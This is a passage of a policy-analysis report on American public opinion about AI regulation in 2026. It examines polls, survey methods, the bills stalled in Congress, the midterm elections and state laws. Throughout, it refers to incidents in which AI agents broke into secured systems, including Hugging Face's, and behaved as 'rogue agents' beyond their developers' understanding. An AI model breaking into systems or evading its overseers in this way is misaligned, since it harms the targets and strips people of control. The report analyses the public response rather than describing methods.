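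Amodei's essay is also partly a result of the incidents, because he gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for writing it. If the essay alarmed someone who had never heard of Hugging Face, the attack still influenced that person indirectly. A researcher therefore has to decide whether "the effect of the disclosures" means the effect of reading about the break-ins or the effect of everything that followed from them. The second could be much larger and is probably the one that matters to politicians.

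Fear for jobs was widespread long before July. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that in early June 53% feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. This fear could explain much of the earlier decline in opinion, but it could explain the faster change in autumn only if it grew sharply after August.

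In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 71% of Americans in August 2025 were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The 13-point difference is not a trend, because a threat to workers can also mean lower pay or closer surveillance, and the later figure covers only registered voters.

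The dispute over data centres also began before the first disclosure. In March, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. In May, Ipsos found that 22% had heard a lot about the national debate over building them and another 47% had heard a little. Most people had therefore already heard of the issue, but it may have grown more important as building continued and candidates took it up. By October, 56% of voters wanted limits on construction.

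Navigator found some evidence that data centres were not the main cause. When it asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that includes cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. The economy and society were each chosen by 35%. Higher energy costs were also an option but did not make the top three. However, this was a single survey, and the figures are for all respondents. People who had recently come to see AI as a priority might have answered differently. Some of those who chose safety and security could also have been thinking of telephone scams rather than AI misbehaviour.

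The midterm campaign is the most plausible rival explanation for the autumn rise. Campaigning for the 3 November congressional elections intensified in the same weeks as AI climbed Navigator's list. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. Voters who heard candidates argue about AI every week might well decide that Congress should deal with it.

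The timing does not rule out this explanation. Repeating Navigator's question after the election could help test it. If AI quickly returned to about 11%, the campaign would look like the main cause, although attention to the break-ins might have faded at the same time. If it stayed at 21% or kept rising, the campaign would look less important. Even then, the two causes overlap, because candidates also talked about AI in response to the summer's news.

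Pessimism about the economy could also have affected opinion. Ipsos's consumer sentiment index hardly changed from July to September (51.0, 49.4, then 50.5), so it cannot explain changes in those months. It then fell to 45.2, the lowest since 2011, in interviews that ended on 1 October, just as Navigator was beginning its October survey. In that survey, 49% of people who were worried about their finances or the economy felt more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who were confident. But people who are short of money have more reason to choose inflation or jobs as a priority, which would make them less likely to include AI in their top five.

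Given the timing, Coxon and the September essay could not have caused any change in August, and a steady earlier trend cannot fully explain the autumn rise. The most likely main causes are therefore the disclosures and the election campaign, with data centres and jobs contributing to both the campaign and the general unease.

### Whether people who followed the news answered differently

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had kept up with reports that leading AI developers wanted slower progress and closer oversight. That figure doesn't measure how many knew about the break-ins, because someone could have heard about Amodei's essay without knowing what had happened at Hugging Face. People also tend to overstate how much news they follow, especially when a pollster has just described the story to them.

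The Straits Times does not give separate results for people who had followed the calls and people who had not. If the 69% who had followed them accounted for the whole three-point rise in negative views since August, the share of that group with a negative view would have risen by about 4.3 points (3 ÷ 0.69). That is still a modest change for people who had heard the companies themselves ask for restraint.

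Even a large gap between the two groups would not show that the news had changed anyone's mind, because people who follow AI closely already held different views from those who don't. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it and 44% were excited about it, compared with 31% and 12% of those who knew hardly anything. Someone who polled people only in September could easily mistake these existing differences for an effect of the summer's news.

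### How to isolate the effect of a disclosure

Ipsos polled Americans about Iran on 10–12 July, just before the announcement about Hugging Face. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,248 adults on 24–26 July, after that announcement but before Anthropic's disclosure. If two polls with those dates asked the same AI question, comparing the answers could isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story.

Samples of that size would still miss a small effect. The margin of error on a change between polls would be almost four points, as with the August and September polls. Reducing it to two points would take about 4,500 people in each poll, roughly the size of the October Reuters/Ipsos sample.

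A cheaper method is a panel study, in which researchers interview the same people twice. Suppose 1,277 people answer the question about AI's impact on society before and after a disclosure. Seven in every 100 move to a negative answer, four in every 100 move away from one, and the rest do not switch. The net rise is three points, as it was between August and September, but the margin is now much smaller:

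margin = 1.96 × √( (0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03²) / 1,277 ) = 1.8 points

The rise would be too large to be chance if it had come from a panel, which interviews the same people each time. Two separate samples differ partly because they contain different people, and a panel removes that source of error. It also shows how many people changed their minds in each direction, which two separate polls cannot. A net rise of three points might come from three people in 100 becoming more negative, or from 20 becoming more negative and 17 less so.

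The second interview should also ask which stories people had heard. Suppose the share with a negative view rises from 38% to 44% among those who had heard about the break-in, and from 32% to 34% among those who had not. The first group was more negative from the start, so the final gap of ten points would overstate the effect of the news. The first group's extra rise, 6 − 2 = 4 points, is a better estimate.

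That estimate assumes that without the break-in, opinion in both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is doubtful, because people who follow one AI story probably follow others. The assumption would be reasonable for two interviews a week apart with little other AI news, but not for interviews in August and October 2026. The first interview could also affect the result by making people pay more attention to AI.

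Researchers cannot know when the next disclosure will come, so they would need to start interviewing people before it happens. They could recruit a large panel, question a different random group of 200 members every day, and compare answers from the five days before a disclosure with answers from the five days after. Each period would include 1,000 people, and the margin of error on a change between them would be about 4.2 points. Interviewing the earlier group again after the disclosure could reduce that margin.

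This design would suit the autumn of 2026 particularly well because OpenAI disclosed several incidents on known dates. If opinion moved after each disclosure but not between disclosures, the election campaign would be a much less convincing explanation.

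## How firm the support for regulation is

Most Americans already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI before the disclosures of 2026. Such support can be fragile, because respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety. Pollsters can test it by adding a drawback or an alternative to the question, and support for AI rules holds up in most of these tests. It is weaker when the question is who should write the rules, and few pollsters have named a drawback that respondents would feel.

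### Questions that are easy to say yes to

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans thought in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Another 26% thought it had done about the right amount, and 8% too much. Even among the few who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little.

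The center asked mostly the same people the question again in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the new figure at 68%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Over the same months, opposition to data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large shift.

Support was higher still in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults taken on 18–19 June, four weeks before the first disclosure. Of those polled, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results.

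These figures could be too high because of agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Suppose that 70% of people really favour independent review and 30% do not, but one in five people in each group agrees with any proposal. Measured support will be 76% (0.8 × 70 + 20). If the pollster asks a similar sample whether companies should be free to skip the review, 44% will agree (0.8 × 30 + 20). The two results add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points come from the people who agree with any proposal.

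Even a bias that strong would explain little of Verasight's result. If 20% of respondents agreed with any statement, support among the rest would still be 86% ((89 − 20) ÷ 0.8). Support among the rest would be as low as 50% only if 78% of respondents agreed automatically.

The lack of a "not sure" answer probably matters more. Verasight's results, 89% in favour and 11% against, include no undecided respondents. Similarly, 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. But when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. The questions differ, so the fall from 80% to 49% is not due only to the answer options. Still, many people who support a government power when asked about it alone seem to have no settled view of when the government should have the final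 say.

Neither survey mentioned a downside to regulation. This matters because most people do not work in AI, so they see possible benefits from restricting it and no downside in their daily lives, as David Byler, a pollster at Noble Predictive Insights, explains in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Slower development as the cost

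In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 91% said guardrails for AI were important when no downside was mentioned, so the warning about slower development seems to have put off very few people.

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between rules and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents to the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if that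 slowed progress, while 23% wanted them to move fast despite mistakes.

However, for the 64% of adults who told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast, slower development is another reason to support regulation rather than a drawback. None of these questions asked people to give up something they expect to gain from AI, which would be a harder test of their support. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, so a pollster could ask whether they would still want independent standards if those standards delayed a new cancer drug by two years.

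Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. About three-quarters of respondents wanted companies to slow down (47%) or to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%). The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or gave no opinion.

CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, because a halt that lasts only until someone has checked a system's safety is much milder than a complete stop. The wish to slow AI down is also several years old. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey of 1,001 people in which 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

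### The race with China

Most people in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In Gallup's survey, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80% preferred rules to faster development, so at least 59% held both views.

The two views are compatible if China also slows down, or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. Otherwise, people will have to choose between them. When pollsters have asked people to choose, large majorities have favoured caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters favoured careful development to manage risks to the United States, and 20% favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead of other countries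 first.

These results are weaker than they look, because voters could choose the careful option and still assume that America would stay ahead of China. Some people do reject the race. Stephanie Stewart, the science teacher in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that she did not see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

Democrats and Republicans disagree far more about an international agreement than about safety rules, although such an agreement is the obvious way to slow AI development without falling behind other countries. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and six in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently.

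### Choosing between standards, a ban and no rules

Some people who support mandatory standards might prefer a ban, and others might be content with voluntary rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared these options in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute, a think tank that polls the public on AI policy, used volunteer panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, about what a simple random sample of 540 people would give.

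| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. It had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21%, a third as much, when the alternative was mandatory standards. The first figure alone therefore doesn't prove that Americans want a ban.

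Views on data centres followed the same pattern. A local ban won by 57% to 21% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, including safety requirements and worker retraining, the ban lost by 47% to 38%.

The 78% for standards over no regulation came from the least demanding comparison in the table. The standards were described as a way to stop AI from being used to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the alternative, which few people would choose, left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Lighter rules did better when they sounded more attractive. Voluntary review got 22%, company-led standards got 24%, and a "light touch" got 20% against formal review like that for new drugs.

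The survey's highest figures came from statements that offered only "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" as answers. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Agreement averaged 84% across the three statements in this format, while support for oversight averaged 68% across the five questions that asked people to choose between oversight and a lighter approach. Agreement bias may explain part of the gap, but an off switch is also easier to support than a government review, since respondents didn't have to say who would control it or when they could use it. The AI Policy Institute accepts that the size of the majority depends on the question.

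Support was less firm among young people. Half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review. In Fox's May poll, which used a random sample, 66% of those under 30 put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, slightly more than the 70% of the oldest group who did. Young people may be unhappy with what the government has done but less willing than older people to give up innovation to protect the public.

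### After hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tests whether people support regulation only because they have never heard a good argument against it. It gives them a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side before asking for their decision. Experts from both sides check the material. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the results for 1,202 adults surveyed between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

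The main questions were about AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulation convincing, including the claims that caution would hurt innovation and that companies could respond to risks faster than the government. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for regulation convincing.

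After considering both sides, 79% of respondents favoured requiring these programs to pass a government test before use, and 78% favoured government audits of those already in use. Since 59% found an objection convincing, at least 38% must have done so and still supported the test (59 + 79 − 100).

Support for the test and the audits had also changed little since March 2024, when 81% favoured the test and 77% the audits. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell more, from 81% to 74%.

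This survey is better evidence of firm support than any question that mentions a drawback of regulation in half a sentence, but it has limits. Respondents came from volunteer panels and read the arguments without party leaders or advertisements telling them which side to take. A hiring program that discriminates is a different problem from an agent that breaks out of a test, and the survey did not cover frontier models.

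### An experiment in seven countries

In a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, such as flats with different kitchen sizes and rents. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters to people. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to AI rules in December 2025, surveying 14,239 adults, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

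Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and they varied in three ways:

- The purpose was to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
- The author was the government or technology firms.
- The rules applied at the national or international level.

A computer assigned these features at random, so the effect of each one can be measured separately from the others.

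Lundgren and Tallberg report how often people chose a proposal with a given feature, known as the feature's marginal mean. A feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. People chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. Government authorship and international rules each had an advantage of only about 3 points.

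These averages understate the preferences, because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and it could not affect the choice. If *p* is the share choosing safety when the purposes differed, then

0.56 = 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p*

and *p* is about 0.61. By the same calculation, about 53% chose the government's proposal over one from technology firms. Safety therefore has a clear lead, though a smaller one than the 80% to 19% by which Fox's voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation. The preference for government authorship is slight.

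| Country | Preferred purpose | Preferred author | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
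| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

Respondents who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed. This suggests support for safety rules could grow if incidents make AI seem more dangerous, and shrink if people get used to AI.

Many respondents were not reading closely. About 39% failed a strict attention check, and people chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time. The proposals' features were assigned at random, so the order does not favour any of them, and the results were slightly stronger among respondents who passed the check. The experiment also had no option for leaving AI unregulated, so it measures which rules people prefer but not how many would rather have none.

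### Who should write the rules

American polls seem to disagree about whether the public wants the government or the industry in charge. The AI Policy Institute found a clear lead for government-led standards. But in Fox's May poll, 54% wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to make rules for companies and 53% wanted companies to write shared rules together.

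The main difference is that Fox and Gallup let people choose both companies and the government. Many people want the two to share the work, as CBS also found. Only 16% in Gallup's survey would let each company make its own rules.

In Fox's December poll, 26% chose the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The combined 61% for government is almost the same as the 62% for government-led standards in the institute's survey. Support for government can look lower in the Fox poll because it listed the three separately, which left the technology industry as the top single answer with 28%.

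People are less sure which level of government should act. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, but a third were not sure. Half of the institute's respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating it.

### Whether sponsors affect the results

A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the questions, their wording and which results to headline. The AI Policy Institute promotes its findings as evidence of an "AI safety majority". Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in technology, so it could have an interest in showing weaker support for regulation. The table compares their results with those of news organisations and a university.

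| Survey | For rules or caution | For speed or opportunity | Rules or caution among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (December 2025) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Axios Harris, reported by The Daily Beast (2025) | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project) | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| AI Policy Institute (June 2026) | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (September 2026) | 86% | 9% | 91% |

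The institute's respondents chose between focusing on safety review and focusing on the opportunities of AI. Although the institute has an interest in regulation, its poll has the lowest share for rules, partly because 12% were unsure, and is near the bottom of the range even without them. The two highest figures in the last column come from questions that mentioned slower development as a drawback, though Quinnipiac's respondents could only support or oppose a single proposal.

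Wording also affects how far apart the parties seem. In the institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. A Republican who wants strict standards may be reluctant to criticise a government led by Donald Trump. Polls about hypothetical rules may therefore overstate how much the parties would agree on a real bill that Trump had supported or opposed.

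### Doubts about government power

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has the strongest evidence that Americans also worry about regulation. Its *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports that 72% of 1,000 people surveyed in January were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating "human-made expression that uses AI". The same share were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI.

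The question was about expression, such as a video someone makes with an AI tool, so the result is not evidence that 72% oppose safety tests for frontier models. "Somewhat concerned" is also an easy answer to give, and 35% were very or extremely concerned. But FIRE found just as many people worried that officials could use laws on AI-generated content to suppress criticism of themselves, and 41% were very or extremely worried about that.

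Yet 80% in the Maryland survey supported banning deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) from political advertisements. Unless public opinion changed greatly in five months, many people must both support such a ban and worry about how politicians would use it. Their support could depend on the law's details, and a clear exemption for satire and political criticism might keep support that a vague ban would lose.

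Many people also distrust rules proposed by the industry. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43% said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% did not know enough to say. This distrust applies to industry proposals rather than to regulation itself, but it could weaken support for a law that opponents can portray as the work of Anthropic or OpenAI.

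Most Americans also lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, so a new agency that made an early mistake would have little goodwill to draw on.

### How much people care

People can consistently support regulation without it affecting how they vote. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Tim Malloy of Quinnipiac says that about seven in 10 people would rather vote for a candidate who wants guardrails for AI than for one who wants to press ahead. But the candidates in this question differed only on AI. Real candidates also differ on prices, healthcare and other issues, and far more Americans name the cost of living as a top issue than name AI.

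Someone who wants strict AI rules can still vote for a candidate who opposes them if that candidate has a better plan for lowering rents. The number of such voters matters more to a politician than the size of the majority that supports strict rules. A pollster could estimate that number with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical candidates who differ on both AI and the cost of living. The results would show how often people give up their preferred position on one issue to get their preferred position on the other.

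Party loyalty could also change opinions that people hold weakly. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any issue. Only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans gave that answer on immigration. Many voters had not yet connected AI with either party, so a bipartisan law is possible, but party leaders could also divide the majority by taking opposite sides.

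## Whether public opinion has produced oversight

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier models, although most Americans wanted one and members of both parties had written bills. Some states have such laws, but legislators had begun work on most of them before the July disclosures. Before public concern can restrain a developer, politicians must notice it, agree on a text, find time to vote and get the president's signature, and an official must then enforce the law. Congress noticed the concern in September but still has not agreed on a text.

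### How Congress reacted

The leading bills predate the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced theirs in September 2025. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide to the proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a third bill with two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that this bill builds on one that Klobuchar and Thune had taken through committee in the previous Congress.

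Public alarm therefore did not create these proposals, but it could still draw attention to them, as the Exxon Valdez spill did to ideas that Congress had argued about for a decade. Hawley and Blumenthal used the incidents this way in a September letter asking congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the damage agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

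Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seems to have affected the Klobuchar talks faster. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, writes that his warnings "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Her sources called the Klobuchar bill the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought senators might introduce it within a week. But the link to the resignation is Gold's own description, and Congress was about to return from its summer break, so September was also its first real opportunity to respond to the July break-ins. One researcher's warning probably also carried more weight because it followed two months of disclosures.

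The momentum lasted less than three weeks. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators were divided over how far to go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed the committee would not act before the election.

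Several things stopped the bills. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and none of the bills had that much support. The House was about to begin a six-week recess ending after election day, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. Johnson told reporters that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited other priorities and a lack of time.

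None of these leaders argued that voters opposed regulation. Thune disagreed with Trump about whether Congress should act, telling reporters that it could set guardrails for the gravest threats without endangering America's lead. But details such as which department should test models and whether a state may have stricter rules were still in dispute, and negotiators could not settle them from public support for "regulation" alone.

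Everett and Gold reported that Senator John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a "kill switch", a means of shutting down an AI system, which the companies themselves would control. Unanimous consent avoids a long debate, but a single objection blocks the request.

### What the bills would require

The proposals overlap, and different departments would enforce them. The table draws on Crowell & Moring, Roll Call and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which relies on a Senate aide and lobbyists for its description of the Klobuchar draft.

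| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could act against them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, and undergo independent audits and continuing assessments | The commerce secretary, who could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft | Show that they are taking reasonable care to prevent harm | The commerce secretary, who could send in government auditors; federal courts might rule on blocked releases |
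| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit advanced models to tests for dangers such as loss of control | The Energy Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Keep the technical ability to shut down their systems | The homeland security secretary, who could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Not release superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | The new agency |

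Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has a separate framework that would make companies promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over agents. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government measurement laboratory, to lead model testing.

Trahan prefers oversight by the Commerce Department because the public could see its work, whereas she fears that the national security agencies would hide theirs. Reuters notes that the Commerce Department also already employs AI safety researchers. An agency that starts with no experts might not know when to use its legal powers.

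Compulsory incident reporting would have made the clearest difference in 2026. Google, which decided that nobody needed to know about Gemini's break-ins, would have had to report them to an official if the law's definition of an incident covered them. A kill switch would probably have mattered less, because OpenAI's main failure in July was that its leaders did not understand what the agents were doing, and so would not have known to use it. Under the Lieu bill, the government could order a shutdown only after a catastrophe, and none of the incidents was one.

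Some drafts might not cover the incidents at all. Cruz said the bill he was negotiating was about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", and the attack on Hugging Face involved neither. The Sanders bill could be much broader. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, something models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have already done. The definition also mentions speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down, so the bill's reach depends on whether a model must meet every criterion or only some.

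Two other bills would leave enforcement largely to the victims. A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and one from Trahan has a similar purpose. Hugging Face could then seek damages without waiting for a regulator. But victims can't sue over break-ins they never notice, which is another reason to require reports.

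The Associated Press reports that in December there was still no clear consensus on which of these ideas could be included in a final law. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, and a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What voters said in November

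Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November. In CNN's exit poll, which included early voters, 23% said AI and data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American broadcasters have often shared their exit-poll interviews, so the two results may not be independent.

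CNN's poll question combined AI and data centres, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how many voters were worried about AI misbehaviour. A voter could answer "major factor" because of a higher electricity bill, because an employer had replaced them with software, or because they had read about the attack on Hugging Face. The result doesn't show how many voters had each reason.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, reports that 65% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August opposed the construction of data centres in their own communities. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Even if that is 13% of the whole sample, it is at most a fifth of the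 opponents (13 ÷ 65).

But views on data centres are related to views on AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls the centres "a convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future. Since people can sometimes vote on a data centre but not on what OpenAI does in its laboratories, some may have used that vote to register a wider objection. However, people who oppose a data centre because of its noise may also come to dislike AI as a result.

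The ballot measures have not produced oversight of AI developers either. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centres and related construction, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to The Conversation. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A town that refuses a data centre has some control over its land and water, but no more power than before to inspect a model or learn about a break-in.

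### Two readings of the election

Cato, which opposes broad regulation, concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but did not define the election. It cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of 11 issues. These figures are compatible with CNN's 23%, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important.

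Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier AI development and has begun a campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. He told the Associated Press that the few Republicans who have proposed slowing AI down are the start of a wave. Nat Purser, a campaigner who wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress because the public is more engaged than it was a year ago.

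Researchers writing in The Conversation suggest that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and personal characteristics, so Democrats' dislike of data centres does not fully explain it. This does not establish that the issue won votes, since people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's position.

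Other evidence makes it hard to attribute the Democrats' midterm victory to AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that in September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. In CNN's exit poll, 43% trusted neither party on AI. Prices and corruption are a simpler explanation for the victory. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the AP Voter Poll called corruption crucial to their vote, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living.

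Cato's view of the election itself is therefore better supported. Purser and Aroneanu are predicting what politicians will do next, and a small number of strongly motivated voters could influence that more than a national ranking of issues. Both parties also have a reason to compete for the large share of people who trust neither.

### A clearer question in Georgia

One state poll asked about regulation without mentioning data centres. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters between 7 and 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Nearly seven in 10 said the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Trump and the companies had signed their self-policing accord about a week before the poll began, so voters were choosing between two real policy options.

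More regulation of AI was supported by 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. In a separate question, 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres for AI. So at least 14% of Georgia's Republican voters (61 − 47) wanted more regulation of AI but did not oppose more data centres. This is a good reason not to treat votes against data centres as a measure of support for AI safety rules.

The question pushed people to pick a side. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican, told the newspaper that the government and the companies should both be accountable. Alvanetta Alexander, a Democrat and a nurse, would accept a third-party regulator in place of the government. Neither wants companies left to oversee themselves, but they might not support the same bill.

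A Republican senator from a state like Georgia could read this poll as a sign that voters would accept a vote for federal rules. It is weaker evidence that a senator who didn't vote for them would lose votes, because it measured what voters want but not whether they would switch parties to get it.

### What the states have done

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California and New York both enacted laws before the July disclosures, when the public had not yet heard of rogue agents. California's first law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

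Illinois has enacted SB 315. The state's legislators normally finish their regular session at the end of May, so they probably voted on the bill before the disclosures, even if the governor signed it afterwards.

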